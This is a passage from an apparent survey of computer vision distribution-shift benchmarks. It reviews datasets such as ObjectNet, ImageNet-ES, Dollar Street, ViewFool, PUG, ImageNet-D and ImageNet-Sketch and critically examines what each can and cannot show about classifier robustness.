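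*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on people that partly settles whether the photographs are too hard. The experiment used 2,500 photographs each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, covering the same 50 classes and cropped around the object. More than 2,600 online workers saw the photographs for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, then chose one of the 50 classes. They found the two sets about equally hard. In a smaller laboratory test, 12 people who saw photographs for 10 seconds were almost always right.

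Classifiers still did worse on the cropped ObjectNet photographs than on the cropped ImageNet ones, so clutter cannot explain the whole drop. The gap was widest for photographs that people took longest to recognise. The near-perfect human scores suggest that wrong labels are rare, at least in these classes. But Mayo and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create ObjectNet, chose classes that were easy to tell apart, so their results don't show how much confusable pairs like padlocks and combination locks contribute to the drop.

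ObjectNet was also meant to avoid objects partly hidden behind others, a common difficulty. In *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022), the team announced a version that would focus on such objects. Their preliminary experiments suggested that models adapt easily when researchers paste something over an object, but much less easily when a real object is in the way. They also noted that CLIP and similar models had by then narrowed the original gap considerably.

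### Changing only the light and the camera

ObjectNet's workers used their own phones and whatever light they had. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) varied the camera and the lighting while keeping the picture the same. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with the ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

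The camera had three manual settings. ISO controls how strongly the camera amplifies the light, shutter speed how long it collects light, and aperture the size of the opening that lets light in. The test half of the set has 27 combinations of these settings for each picture and lighting condition, plus five shots with automatic exposure.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
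|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h, trained on two billion captioned web images | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g, trained on 142 million selected images | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The pictures are identical in every column, so the ResNet-50's loss of 54 points under automatic exposure must come from photographing the screen. The right manual setting recovers most of that loss. EfficientNet-B0 with that setting is more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. Baek and colleagues found the best setting by checking which one gave the highest accuracy on the test pictures, so it is more a target than a usable result. Turning the lamps on or off could also change accuracy by up to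 18 points with the same camera settings, so a setting that works in one room may fail in another.

Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, and these are not always the ones that classifiers handle best. Some photographs taken at the settings where classifiers were most accurate were so pale that people struggled to see what they showed, while some taken at the settings where classifiers did worst were easy for people to make out.

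Baek and colleagues also found that training a ResNet-50 on digitally altered images did not prepare it for real changes in light and exposure. After they fine-tuned it with two strong methods of altering its training images, its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.4% on digitally distorted photographs but fell slightly on ImageNet-ES, from 49.6% to 49.1%. When they replaced half of the training images with photographs from the half of ImageNet-ES not used for testing, accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose to 55.8%.

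A screen is flat and gives off its own light, so ImageNet-ES cannot include the shadows and reflections of a real object under a lamp. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a follow-up set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs under six kinds of lighting. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these show printed pictures instead of a screen. Prints reflect the room's light as most objects do, but they are still flat.

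### Sorting by year, camera and country

Staging photographs takes a lot of work, but many collections already record when, where and how each picture was taken. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues) builds two test sets from such records. Each has its own training set, so neither measures how well an ImageNet classifier transfers directly.

StreetView StoreFronts contains shop fronts cropped from Google Street View. The classifier assigns each shop to one of 20 business types, and the labels come from Google Maps listings. All 200,000 training images show shops in the United States, Mexico or Canada, photographed in 2019 with a new camera system. Each of the four shifted test sets changes the location, year or camera system and keeps the other two the same. A ResNet-50 had the following error rates.

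| Test images | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Same countries, year and camera as in training | 27.2% |
| Older camera | 28.6% |
| 2017 | 27.7% |
| 2018 | 28.3% |
| France | 56.7% |

Changing the year or camera barely affected the error rate, but the error rate in France was more than twice the baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed different architecture and shop design in the French images, but no consistent visual sign of the year or camera. They tried four ways of altering the training images. None reduced the error rate in France by much, and the best brought it down only to 55.4%.

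The records show which country each photograph comes from, but not which differences between countries affect the classifier. French shops have French signs and perhaps a different mix of businesses, so part of the increase might be label shift instead of a change in how each type of shop looks. Investigating this on the same images would be hard because each copy of the dataset could be kept for only 30 days. That limit also prevented Hendrycks and colleagues from testing larger models or other kinds of training.

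DeepFashion Remixed is an existing collection of clothing photographs sorted by the garment's size in the picture, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. Because a photograph can show several garments, models are scored by mean average precision. For each type of garment, the model ranks the photographs by its confidence that the garment is present, and it gets a higher score when the photographs that contain the garment are nearer the top. The final score is the average over all types. A ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on photographs like those in training and an average of 55.1 over the eight shifted sets.

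| Property | Score in one shifted set | Score in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the garment | Small: 39.4 | Large: 73.0 |
| Amount covered | Little or none: 51.5 | Most: 41.2 |
| Viewpoint | Not worn: 50.5 | Side or back: 63.2 |
| Zoom | Medium: 48.7 | Large: 73.3 |

Some of these results would be odd if each set differed from the training photographs in only one way. Garments with little or nothing in front of them should be easier to recognise than the partly covered ones used in training, but the score on them fell by 26 points. Medium zoom also lowered the score much more than large zoom. A likely reason is that the sorted sets also differ in other ways, such as which garments they contain and how common each one is, which affects average precision. The viewpoint shift is also unclear, because the written description gives side and back views as the training condition but the results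 list them as a shift.

Larger models, extra training data and altered training images all raised scores on DeepFashion Remixed slightly, but scores mostly rose as much on the ordinary photographs as on the shifted ones. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they tested helped with every kind of shift.

### The same household objects in different countries

France is a fairly mild test of geography because it is a rich country with Street View coverage and familiar kinds of shops. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used Dollar Street, a collection of pictures that photographers took of everyday things, such as soap, spices and toothbrushes, in homes with very different incomes. At the time, the collection covered 264 homes in 54 countries. The paper tested five commercial recognition services and one model trained on public data.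 Each system used its own vocabulary, so annotators judged whether any of its first five answers matched the label.

Accuracy was about 10% lower for photographs from homes with a monthly income below $50 than for those from homes with more than $3,500, and all six systems showed this pattern. Accuracy was also about 15 to 20 points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Most of the systems identified a bar of soap photographed in Nepal as food, while several recognised a soap dispenser photographed in Britain as a bathroom item. The systems also had trouble recognising toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom.

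DeVries and colleagues suggested two reasons for this. The ImageNet photographs they could place on a map came mostly from North America and Europe, with far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population. People had also collected the images with English search terms, and a Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi returns quite different pictures from one in English.

Both reasons concern the training images, but the labels also matter. Dollar Street labels some objects by function, so "refrigerator" can mean the pots a family uses to keep food cool. A system that answers "pot" may be marked wrong even though it has described the picture correctly. This is no longer pure covariate shift, because people in different places would give different labels to the same image. The study's annotators all lived in the United States, which could make the problem worse, although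 DeVries and colleagues thought the effect was very small. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses the labeling problem by describing each object in Dollar Street by its function. Dollar Street has grown since the study to 38,479 images from 63 countries, but its coverage remains uneven, with 4,704 images from India and 45 from Canada.

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) compared nearly 100 models and found that, as ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on the usual shifted test sets improved up to 2.5 times as fast as on crowdsourced photographs from around the world. The accuracy gap between regions was three times as large for the strongest models as for the weakest. A developer who looks only at scores on sets such as ImageNetV2 would therefore overestimate how much a new model has improved for many users.

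Collecting more web images may not fix this either. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions for 20 common things, such as houses and roads, in three large training sets, including the English part of LAION. It found that the sets represented different parts of the world very unequally.

### Describing the differences afterwards

Most photographs have no record of the object's pose or of what is in front of it, but people can add that information later. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) provides such labels for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images. An annotator compared each image with three typical images from the same class, which were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. The annotator then marked which of 16 factors made the image different, such as pose, background, texture, darker lighting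 or an object in the way.

Annotators ticked pose for about 80% of the validation images and background for about 70%, so these two said little about any one image. Annotators had also written a short explanation for each image, and the researchers used a language model to find the ticked factor closest in meaning to it. They treated this as the main factor and calculated an error ratio for each one:

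error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with that main factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images)

A ratio of 1 means the model fails on these images as often as on any others, and a ratio of 2 means it fails twice as often. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy overall, the ratio was slightly above 2 for unusual texture, for objects partly hidden by others, and for unusual subcategories, such as a minivan in a class of cars. Across 2,200 models, the pattern was similar for nearly all designs and training methods.

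In ImageNet-X, models did relatively well on images whose main factor was pose or background, although these properties seem to cause a lot of trouble in ObjectNet. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a dog that looks left instead of right counts as a different pose in ImageNet-X, whereas an ObjectNet chair may be upside down on a bed. Pose and background are also the main factors for about 60% of the validation images, so they largely determine the average they are compared with.

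Other factors are so rare that their ratios are uncertain. Only 80 validation images have another object in the way as their main factor, and only 41 have several objects. With an error rate of about 33% on 80 images, sampling error alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7. Each image also had only one annotator.

A high ratio for texture may also arise partly because ImageNet's builders mislabelled many of those images. Idrissi and colleagues checked ImageNet's labels against corrected ones and found that the original labels were least accurate for the same factors on which the best models scored lowest. Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between the factors and the time people needed to recognise an object, so the factors don't describe what makes an image hard for people.

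### Which causes each method can isolate

ObjectNet can be used to test whether objects are harder to recognise outside their usual room, because workers were randomly assigned a room for each photograph, such as a kitchen or a bedroom for a frying pan. Differences between pans, phone cameras and homes should therefore balance out over many photographs, leaving the effect of the room and any bias due to rejected photographs. The room's effect is harder to isolate in Dollar Street and ImageNet-X. In Dollar Street, a toothbrush outside a bathroom usually belongs to a poorer household, where the brush and the light may also be different. In ImageNet-X, an annotator can tick "background" for a pan on a bed, but the same photograph may also show the pan from an odd angle or half under a blanket.

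| Method | What it holds equal | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Staging objects (ObjectNet) | Objects, homes and phones, on average | Rejected photographs and poses that workers could not manage |
| Photographing one picture repeatedly (ImageNet-ES) | Everything in the picture | Effects of the screen itself |
| Sorting by records (StreetView StoreFronts, DeepFashion Remixed) | Only the other recorded properties | Anything that goes along with the sorted property, such as the language of signs |
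| Labelling afterwards (ImageNet-X) | Nothing | Other factors in the same image, wrong labels and the annotator's judgement |

The most tightly controlled methods can test only what a researcher can change, and a researcher cannot randomly assign kitchens to countries. A classifier used in a country will also meet the many differences that come with it. Sorting photographs by place is therefore the practical way to measure how much accuracy falls, although it does not show why. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) added labels to help narrow down the reason. Annotators marked about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with factors like those of ImageNet-X, so researchers can check whether, for example, unusual textures or hidden objects are more common where accuracy is low. Such a correlation would not establish the cause, but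 it could show which properties are worth testing under controlled conditions.

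## Viewpoints and scenes made by 3D rendering and image generators

A 3D renderer can show the same chair from a thousand angles in the same light, which would be impractical for the workers who took ObjectNet's photos. An image generator can show a chair in a swimming pool or a chair made of leather. But a classifier may fail on these pictures because they look unrealistic, or because they don't show a chair at all.

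### Describing a viewpoint with numbers

A 3D model of a bus is a mesh of small triangles with an image of the bus's surface wrapped around it. A renderer calculates a flat picture from the mesh, the surface image, the background, the lights and the camera. If a tester changes one of these and keeps the others fixed, that change must be the cause of any difference in the classifier's answer.

Six numbers describe the bus's position and orientation relative to the camera. Three are angles: yaw turns the bus left or right, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. The other three are its distance from the camera and its horizontal and vertical position in the frame. Some testers move the camera instead of the object, and papers define their axes differently, so a roll of 30 degrees can produce different views in different papers.

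A tester can map a classifier's accuracy by fixing four of the six pose parameters, varying the other two over a grid and recording where the classifier is right. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) maps accuracy over pitch and roll for 15 four-wheeled vehicles. The classifier was right only in small patches, and it got all 15 vehicles wrong in 83% of the poses.

### Random poses

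Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3, a convolutional network, recognised well. They first rendered each object from 36 ordinary views, turning it in 30-degree yaw steps at three distances. Inception-v3 classified 83% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs, so it had no general problem with rendered images. They then chose all three rotation angles at random from the full circle and placed the object's centre anywhere in the frame, at a wide range of distances. Median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%.

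The classifier wouldn't necessarily fail 97% of the time in use. Buses are rarely upside down, and random placement also makes many objects tiny or cuts them off at the edge of the frame. Alcorn and colleagues describe naming an object in an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task.

Their next experiment changed one pose parameter at a time, starting from poses that the classifier got right. The classifier failed on 83% of random new pitches, 81% of new rolls, 69% of new yaws and 42% of sideways shifts. Yaw may cause fewer failures than the other rotations because people photograph vehicles from the front, side and back but seldom from below. The smallest rotation that caused a failure was typically 8 to 10 degrees. However, many of the starting poses were unusual, so the classifier may already have been close to failing.

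AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently got wrong, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so this is little evidence that the two models share a weakness. A test on YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, is more informative. YOLOv3 was right on 81% of a sample of poses that Inception-v3 had recognised, but on only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had got wrong.

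Training on random poses helped very little with new objects. It cut AlexNet's error rate on the 30 training objects to 6.7%, but the rate on seven other objects was still 89.2%.

### Average and worst-viewpoint accuracy

A classifier's accuracy over many viewpoints can be summarised in two ways. Let c(i, v) be 1 if the classifier correctly names object i from viewpoint v, and 0 if it does not. For N objects and M viewpoints:

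average accuracy = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σᵥ c(i, v)

worst-viewpoint accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minᵥ c(i, v)

The second measure is the share of objects that the classifier recognises from every viewpoint. The two can rank classifiers in opposite orders, as in this made-up example with ten objects and ten viewpoints.

| Classifier | Mistakes | Average accuracy | Worst-viewpoint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One viewpoint of every object | 90% | 0% |
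| B | Every viewpoint of two objects | 80% | 80% |

Classifier A is better for sorting a large collection of photographs taken from all sides. Classifier B may be better for a fixed camera, which could photograph every object from the one angle where A performs poorly.

Worst-viewpoint accuracy also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for failures. If a classifier fails on 1% of the views of each object, testing 100 random views per object will find a failure for about 63% of the objects, and testing more views will raise that share. Staged photographs such as ObjectNet's cover too few angles per object to measure worst-viewpoint accuracy, as *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) also points out.

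Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched for bad viewpoints directly. Their method needs only about 100 pictures of an object from different sides, so it also works for real objects that have no ready-made 3D model. From these pictures, it trains a neural radiance field, a small network that gives the colour and density of each point in space. To calculate a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours of the points along it:

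pixel colour = Σᵢ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour at point i, αᵢ is how opaque that point is, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past the points in front of it.

The search looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints, because nobody can place a real camera at one exact position. It adjusts a probability distribution p over viewpoints to maximise

average classification loss over p + λ × entropy of p

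The loss is high when the classifier is wrong, and the entropy is high when the viewpoints are spread out. With λ = 0, the search settled on a narrow region, with a standard deviation in yaw of 4.6 degrees. With λ = 0.01, the value Dong and colleagues used, the standard deviation rose to 21.6 degrees.

They tested two classifiers on 100 synthetic 3D models, limiting the angles and distances so that people could still recognise the objects.

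| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Those used to train the radiance field | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| Random, within the allowed range | 46.0% | 52.5% |
| Drawn from the region that the search found | 11.2% | 17.9% |
| Centre of that region | 2% | 8% |
| The same centre, rendered from the original 3D model | 9% | 12% |

Average accuracy over the allowed range is therefore about 50%, but accuracy at a viewpoint chosen to cause errors is close to zero. The true worst-viewpoint accuracy may be lower still, since a search can miss bad angles. The last two rows differ because the radiance field copies the model imperfectly, which accounts for a few points of the loss.

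Dong and colleagues also made a fixed test set, ImageNet-V, with 100 views of each of the 100 models on a white background. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70 to 80% on natural views, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer. The views come from regions where a ResNet-50 did poorly, so the scores measure neither average nor worst-viewpoint accuracy. As with adversarial filtering, this puts the ResNet-50 and similar classifiers at a disadvantage in any ranking.

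More recent work tests general-purpose vision models, whose features other programs use for many tasks. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) used renderings of 8,200 household products, each seen from 72 viewpoints 5 degrees apart, to find where these features become unstable. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well such models segment an image, or label its parts, when its viewpoint differs from those in the examples they were given. CLIP and three generations of DINO, a family trained on images without labels, were the most robust overall. SigLIP2, which like CLIP learns from images and captions, got much worse at extreme viewpoints. The ranking may be different for classifying objects, which the paper's segmentation task did not test.

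### Whether real objects fail from the same angles

Both teams compared their renderings with real objects. Alcorn and colleagues found photographs of the exact products that 17 of their 3D models represent, such as a particular Mercedes, and rendered each model in the same pose on the same background. Inception-v3 gave the photograph and the rendering the same top label in 71% of 56 pairs. That is fairly good agreement, but many individual failures on renderings might not occur on photographs.

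They also collected 150 web photographs that Inception-v3 misclassified and recreated the poses with their 3D models. The classifier also got 98.3% of the renderings based on unusual-looking photographs wrong, but this is barely above its failure rate on random poses, so it is weak evidence that the renderings are accurate. It got about 45% of the renderings based on typical ImageNet-like photographs right, so the renderings were sometimes easier to classify than the photographs.

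Dong and colleagues tested this more directly by photographing eight real objects with a phone, searching for a bad viewpoint of each, and then filming the object from roughly that position. The ResNet-50 misclassified 81 to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects. It always recognised the eighth, an orange, probably because an orange looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues had likewise found that ball-shaped objects in random poses were much easier to recognise than other objects.

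The test shows that such viewpoints also exist outside renderings, but eight objects are too few to estimate how common they are.

### Scenes from a game engine

The test sets above mostly use plain backgrounds. *PUG* (2023) introduced more realistic scenes made with Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. One set, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. If a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background must be the cause. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds was 80% accurate on the other 14, but one trained on only 30 backgrounds was much less accurate.

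PUG: ImageNet is for testing existing classifiers. It has 88,328 images of 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet classes and varies one factor at a time. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera yaw | Camera roll | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.1% | 26.9% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 83.6% | 56.0% | 41.8% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
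| ViT-Base, trained on more images | 84.3% | 37.5% | 31.7% | 33.0% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 45.6% | 37.4% | 43.1% | 35.0% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 52.3% | 35.7% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

The first column gives accuracy on photographs of all 1,000 classes, while the others give accuracy on renderings of 151 classes. The differences between them therefore reflect the rendering and the choice of classes as well as the factor being varied. Accuracy on unaltered renderings of the same 151 classes would be a better baseline. Changes in camera yaw are common in photographs, yet accuracy under them is only 38 to 56%, which suggests that the renderings are hard to classify even without unusual changes. The very low scores for light may be partly due to scenes that are too dark for people to recognize.

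Comparisons within the table are safer. All five models do better when the camera turns around the object than when it tilts sideways, and the Swin does far better than the ViT-Base, although the two are about equally accurate on photographs. *PUG* reports no significant correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these factors, but 11 models are too few to reliably detect a moderate correlation.

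### Editing photographs with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It can produce a new picture by starting from pure noise, or an altered version of a photograph by starting from that photograph with some noise added.

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the second method to 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals from 373 classes, each with an outline of the animal. To change the animal's size or position, a program cuts it out, fills the hole and puts the altered cut-out back, and the diffusion model then blends the two over several noise levels. To change the background, the program keeps the animal and steers the model towards simpler or busier patterns or, in one version, towards backgrounds that make a classifier fail. The set has 11 edits of each photograph, for a total of 47,872 images.

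| Edit | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 92.7% | 96.4% | 80.0% |
| Noise added and removed, with no other change | −2.0 points | −0.7 | −4.9 |
| Busier background | −13.4 | −4.9 | −15.3 |
| Background steered to cause failure | −29.9 | −16.5 | −36.1 |
| Animal fills 10% of the picture | −7.3 | −2.3 | −12.7 |
| Animal fills 5% of the picture | −21.3 | −9.5 | −25.3 |
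| Animal fills 5% and is moved at random | −26.5 | −12.4 | −28.9 |

The second row is a useful control because it shows how much accuracy falls just from passing a photograph through the diffusion model. Li and colleagues call this loss negligible. It is about a seventh of the drop for busier backgrounds for the ResNet-50, but almost a third for CLIP. The control also doesn't include the cutting and filling needed to resize or move an animal.

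The last row overstates the effect of position because its animals also fill only 5% of the picture. Compared with the row above, moving the animal lowers the score by only three to five points. Size has a larger effect, but part of that loss may be unavoidable, because 5% of a 224 × 224 pixel image is a patch of about 50 × 50 pixels, which may be too small to show the difference between two breeds of dog.

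### Generating difficult pictures from text

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, to generate whole pictures from short descriptions such as "a backpack in the wheat field". They combined each of the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Their set, ImageNet-D (diffusion), is unrelated to ImageNet-D (DomainNet).

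A large version of CLIP recognised about 94 to 96% of these pictures, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the pictures that three versions of CLIP and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 all got wrong.

Keeping only the generated pictures that classifiers get wrong also collects the generator's mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pictures show the wrong object, so every classifier fails on them, and that the classifiers also fail on 2% of the other 990. This filter keeps about 30 pictures, and a third of them show the wrong object, even though the generator was right 99% of the time.

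Students therefore checked the selected pictures, and workers on Mechanical Turk then reviewed the labels. The workers saw each picture with its label and were asked whether they could recognise the object and whether it could be used as the thing the label named. Agreement on a sample was 91.09%. This figure doesn't measure human accuracy, because the workers could see the label and, for a chair, the second question accepts anything a person could sit on. The final set has 4,835 pictures, 3,764 of them with unusual backgrounds.

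A ResNet-101 scored 12.6% on the set, down from 67.7% on ImageNet, and a large vision transformer scored 9.3%, down from 68.7%. The reason for some errors is easy to guess, such as when CLIP mistakes a plunger on a badminton court for a tennis racket. Zhang and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. These models chose between two labels, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP ranked highest, so their scores are not comparable with the classifiers' because random guessing would give 50%.

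To check how much of the difficulty comes from the selection, Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to real ImageNet photographs.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs that the filter kept | ImageNet-D (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA (two choices) | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 (two choices) | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

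All three models did worse on the selected photographs than on the selected generated pictures. Wrong labels probably explain part of the difference, since they are common among the ImageNet photographs that many classifiers fail on. But the filter alone can produce a very low score, so the low scores on ImageNet-D (diffusion) are not evidence that unusual backgrounds and materials are generally hard.

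Classifiers may also be less accurate on generated images because such images are unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 extra training on generated pictures that their four models had recognised. Its accuracy rose by 19 points on ImageNet-D (diffusion) but by less than 5 on ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs. Extra training on ImageNet photographs raised ObjectNet accuracy by just over 3 points. Most of what the model learned from the generated pictures therefore seems to be specific to them.

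### Gradual changes and wrongly drawn objects

For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and applied 14 changes, eight of style and six of weather, at five strengths each. They did not select pictures based on whether classifiers failed on them. For every class and change, they trained a small add-on to the image generator. Strengthening the add-on's effect makes the snow deeper or the drawing more cartoon-like. The add-on is inactive in the early steps of generation, which set the layout, so the object stays roughly the same shape.

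A strong setting can still turn the object into something else. The team used an automatic filter to remove such pictures, based on how well each one matched its description and the unaltered version. On a hand-labelled sample, this filter caught 88% of the wrong pictures and discarded 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based only on CLIP's match with the description caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of those were hard pictures, and losing them would make classifiers look more robust than they are. In a user study of the filtered set, only about 1% of the pictures failed to show their class, and this share does not grow because no later step selects pictures that classifiers get wrong.

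Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on the 192,168 pictures. They scored each model by dividing its total increase in errors by AlexNet's, so lower is better and AlexNet scores 1. A standard vision transformer scored 0.93, while DeiT3, which has nearly the same design but a newer training method, scored 0.61. The standard transformer scored 0.64 when it was first trained without labels on the same training images. Training therefore mattered at least as much as architecture. VMamba, a newer design that reads an image as a sequence, had the best score in the comparison of architectures, 0.57.

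Results also changed with the strength of the effect, which a single average would not show. The standard transformer did best on slightly painted pictures but fell behind other models on strongly painted ones. Errors increased gradually with snow but suddenly with the cartoon style, possibly because classifiers began to answer "comic book", an ImageNet class. That answer counts as an error, although it reasonably describes the picture.

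To compare generated weather with real weather, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a set of photographs sorted by conditions such as rain and fog. Its accuracy stayed near 95% in mild generated weather and then fell, but even at the strongest setting it was higher than on the real bad-weather photographs, so the generated images in this comparison understated the drop on real ones. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the real photographs also differ in quality and size. The generated weather may also be milder than real weather.

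## Sketches, paintings and other renditions collected from the web

The web holds millions of cartoons and paintings, along with photographs of toys, sculptures and embroidery, so a test set can use real renditions instead of generated ones. Such test sets count as natural shifts, but artists choose the pose, background and amount of detail as well as the style, so a classifier can fail on their work for reasons other than style.

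### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang and colleagues built a set of sketches to match ImageNet's validation set in size and classes. For each of the 1,000 classes, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and limited the results to black and white. They took 100 images per class and manually deleted any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 were left, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

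AlexNet recognised 12.0% of the sketches, compared with about 56% of ImageNet photographs. Some of its mistakes suggest that it relied on only one part of a drawing. It labelled a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop. Wang and colleagues then trained it further with a penalty that applied whenever small patches of a picture were enough to predict the class. Accuracy rose only to 13.1%, and the new version made some new mistakes, such as labelling keyboards with missing keys as crossword puzzles. The best of the later results that Wang and colleagues list on the dataset's web page is 30.9%, for a ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture.

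### Copies, stray photographs and wrong labels

Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 images, but Volkov and colleagues report 50,889. The original results fit the larger figure better. Wang and colleagues report that AlexNet classified 6,123 images correctly, or 12.04%, which implies a total of about 50,850. The difference changes a model's accuracy by less than two percentage points, but a total above 50,000 means that not every class has exactly 50 images.

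The flipped and rotated copies matter more for individual classes. In a class with 30 different sketches and 20 mirrored copies, the 50 images would measure a classifier's accuracy little better than the 30 originals alone, because the classifier will usually give the same answer for a sketch and its mirror image. The copies are concentrated in the classes that people rarely draw. Wang and colleagues do not say how many classes needed them.

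Hendrycks and colleagues found the copies when they reused the sketches in ImageNet-R, their own set of renditions. They left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which they describe as incorrectly collected. ImageNet's full name for this class is "pirate, pirate ship", so the search may have returned drawings of people. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R therefore share some images, and results on the two are not independent.

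Some images in these test sets are photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets by hand for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They counted an image as a photograph if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. The ImageNet-Sketch sample had 94% renditions and 5% photographs. The ImageNet-R sample had 86% renditions, 2% photographs and 12% ambiguous images. Many of the ambiguous images may be legitimate renditions, because the rule classed sculptures surrounded by real objects, and tattoos on a clearly visible arm or back, as ambiguous.

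Stray photographs in a set of renditions make the test easier for a model that can recognise objects only in photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model on photographs alone and tested it on seven sets of renditions. Its average accuracy was 22.0% on the sets as released and 17.8% after an automatic filter had removed everything that was not clearly a rendition. The filter may also have removed some of the more realistic paintings and drawings, so the photographs may not account for the whole difference.

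Wrong labels are harder to count. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 2,861 images in ImageNet-Sketch (5.6%) are mislabelled, compared with 1.5% in ImageNet-R. The estimate relies on two models agreeing on a class other than the label. The models may well share more mistakes on pencil drawings than on photographs, which would make the estimate too high, but it also misses wrong labels on images where the models disagree. Guo had one person judge the labels of a sample of sketches from ImageNet-Hard without seeing any model's predictions. Of the labels this person could decide on, 34% were wrong. ImageNet-Hard contains only images that a CLIP model failed on, so the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Sketch as a whole should be much lower.

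### ImageNet-R and the pictures ImageNet left out

ImageNet's builders told annotators to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues instead collected only renditions. They searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers selected the images that matched the class, such as the results for "lighthouse cartoon" that showed a lighthouse. Graduate students then checked the labels and removed images that fitted more than one class. The final set has 30,000 images in 200 classes.

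As in ImageNet-A, the 200 classes are hard to confuse with each other. Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes that people often depict, which favored strawberries over radiators. They also avoided classes such as triceratops, whose images in ImageNet are already largely renditions.

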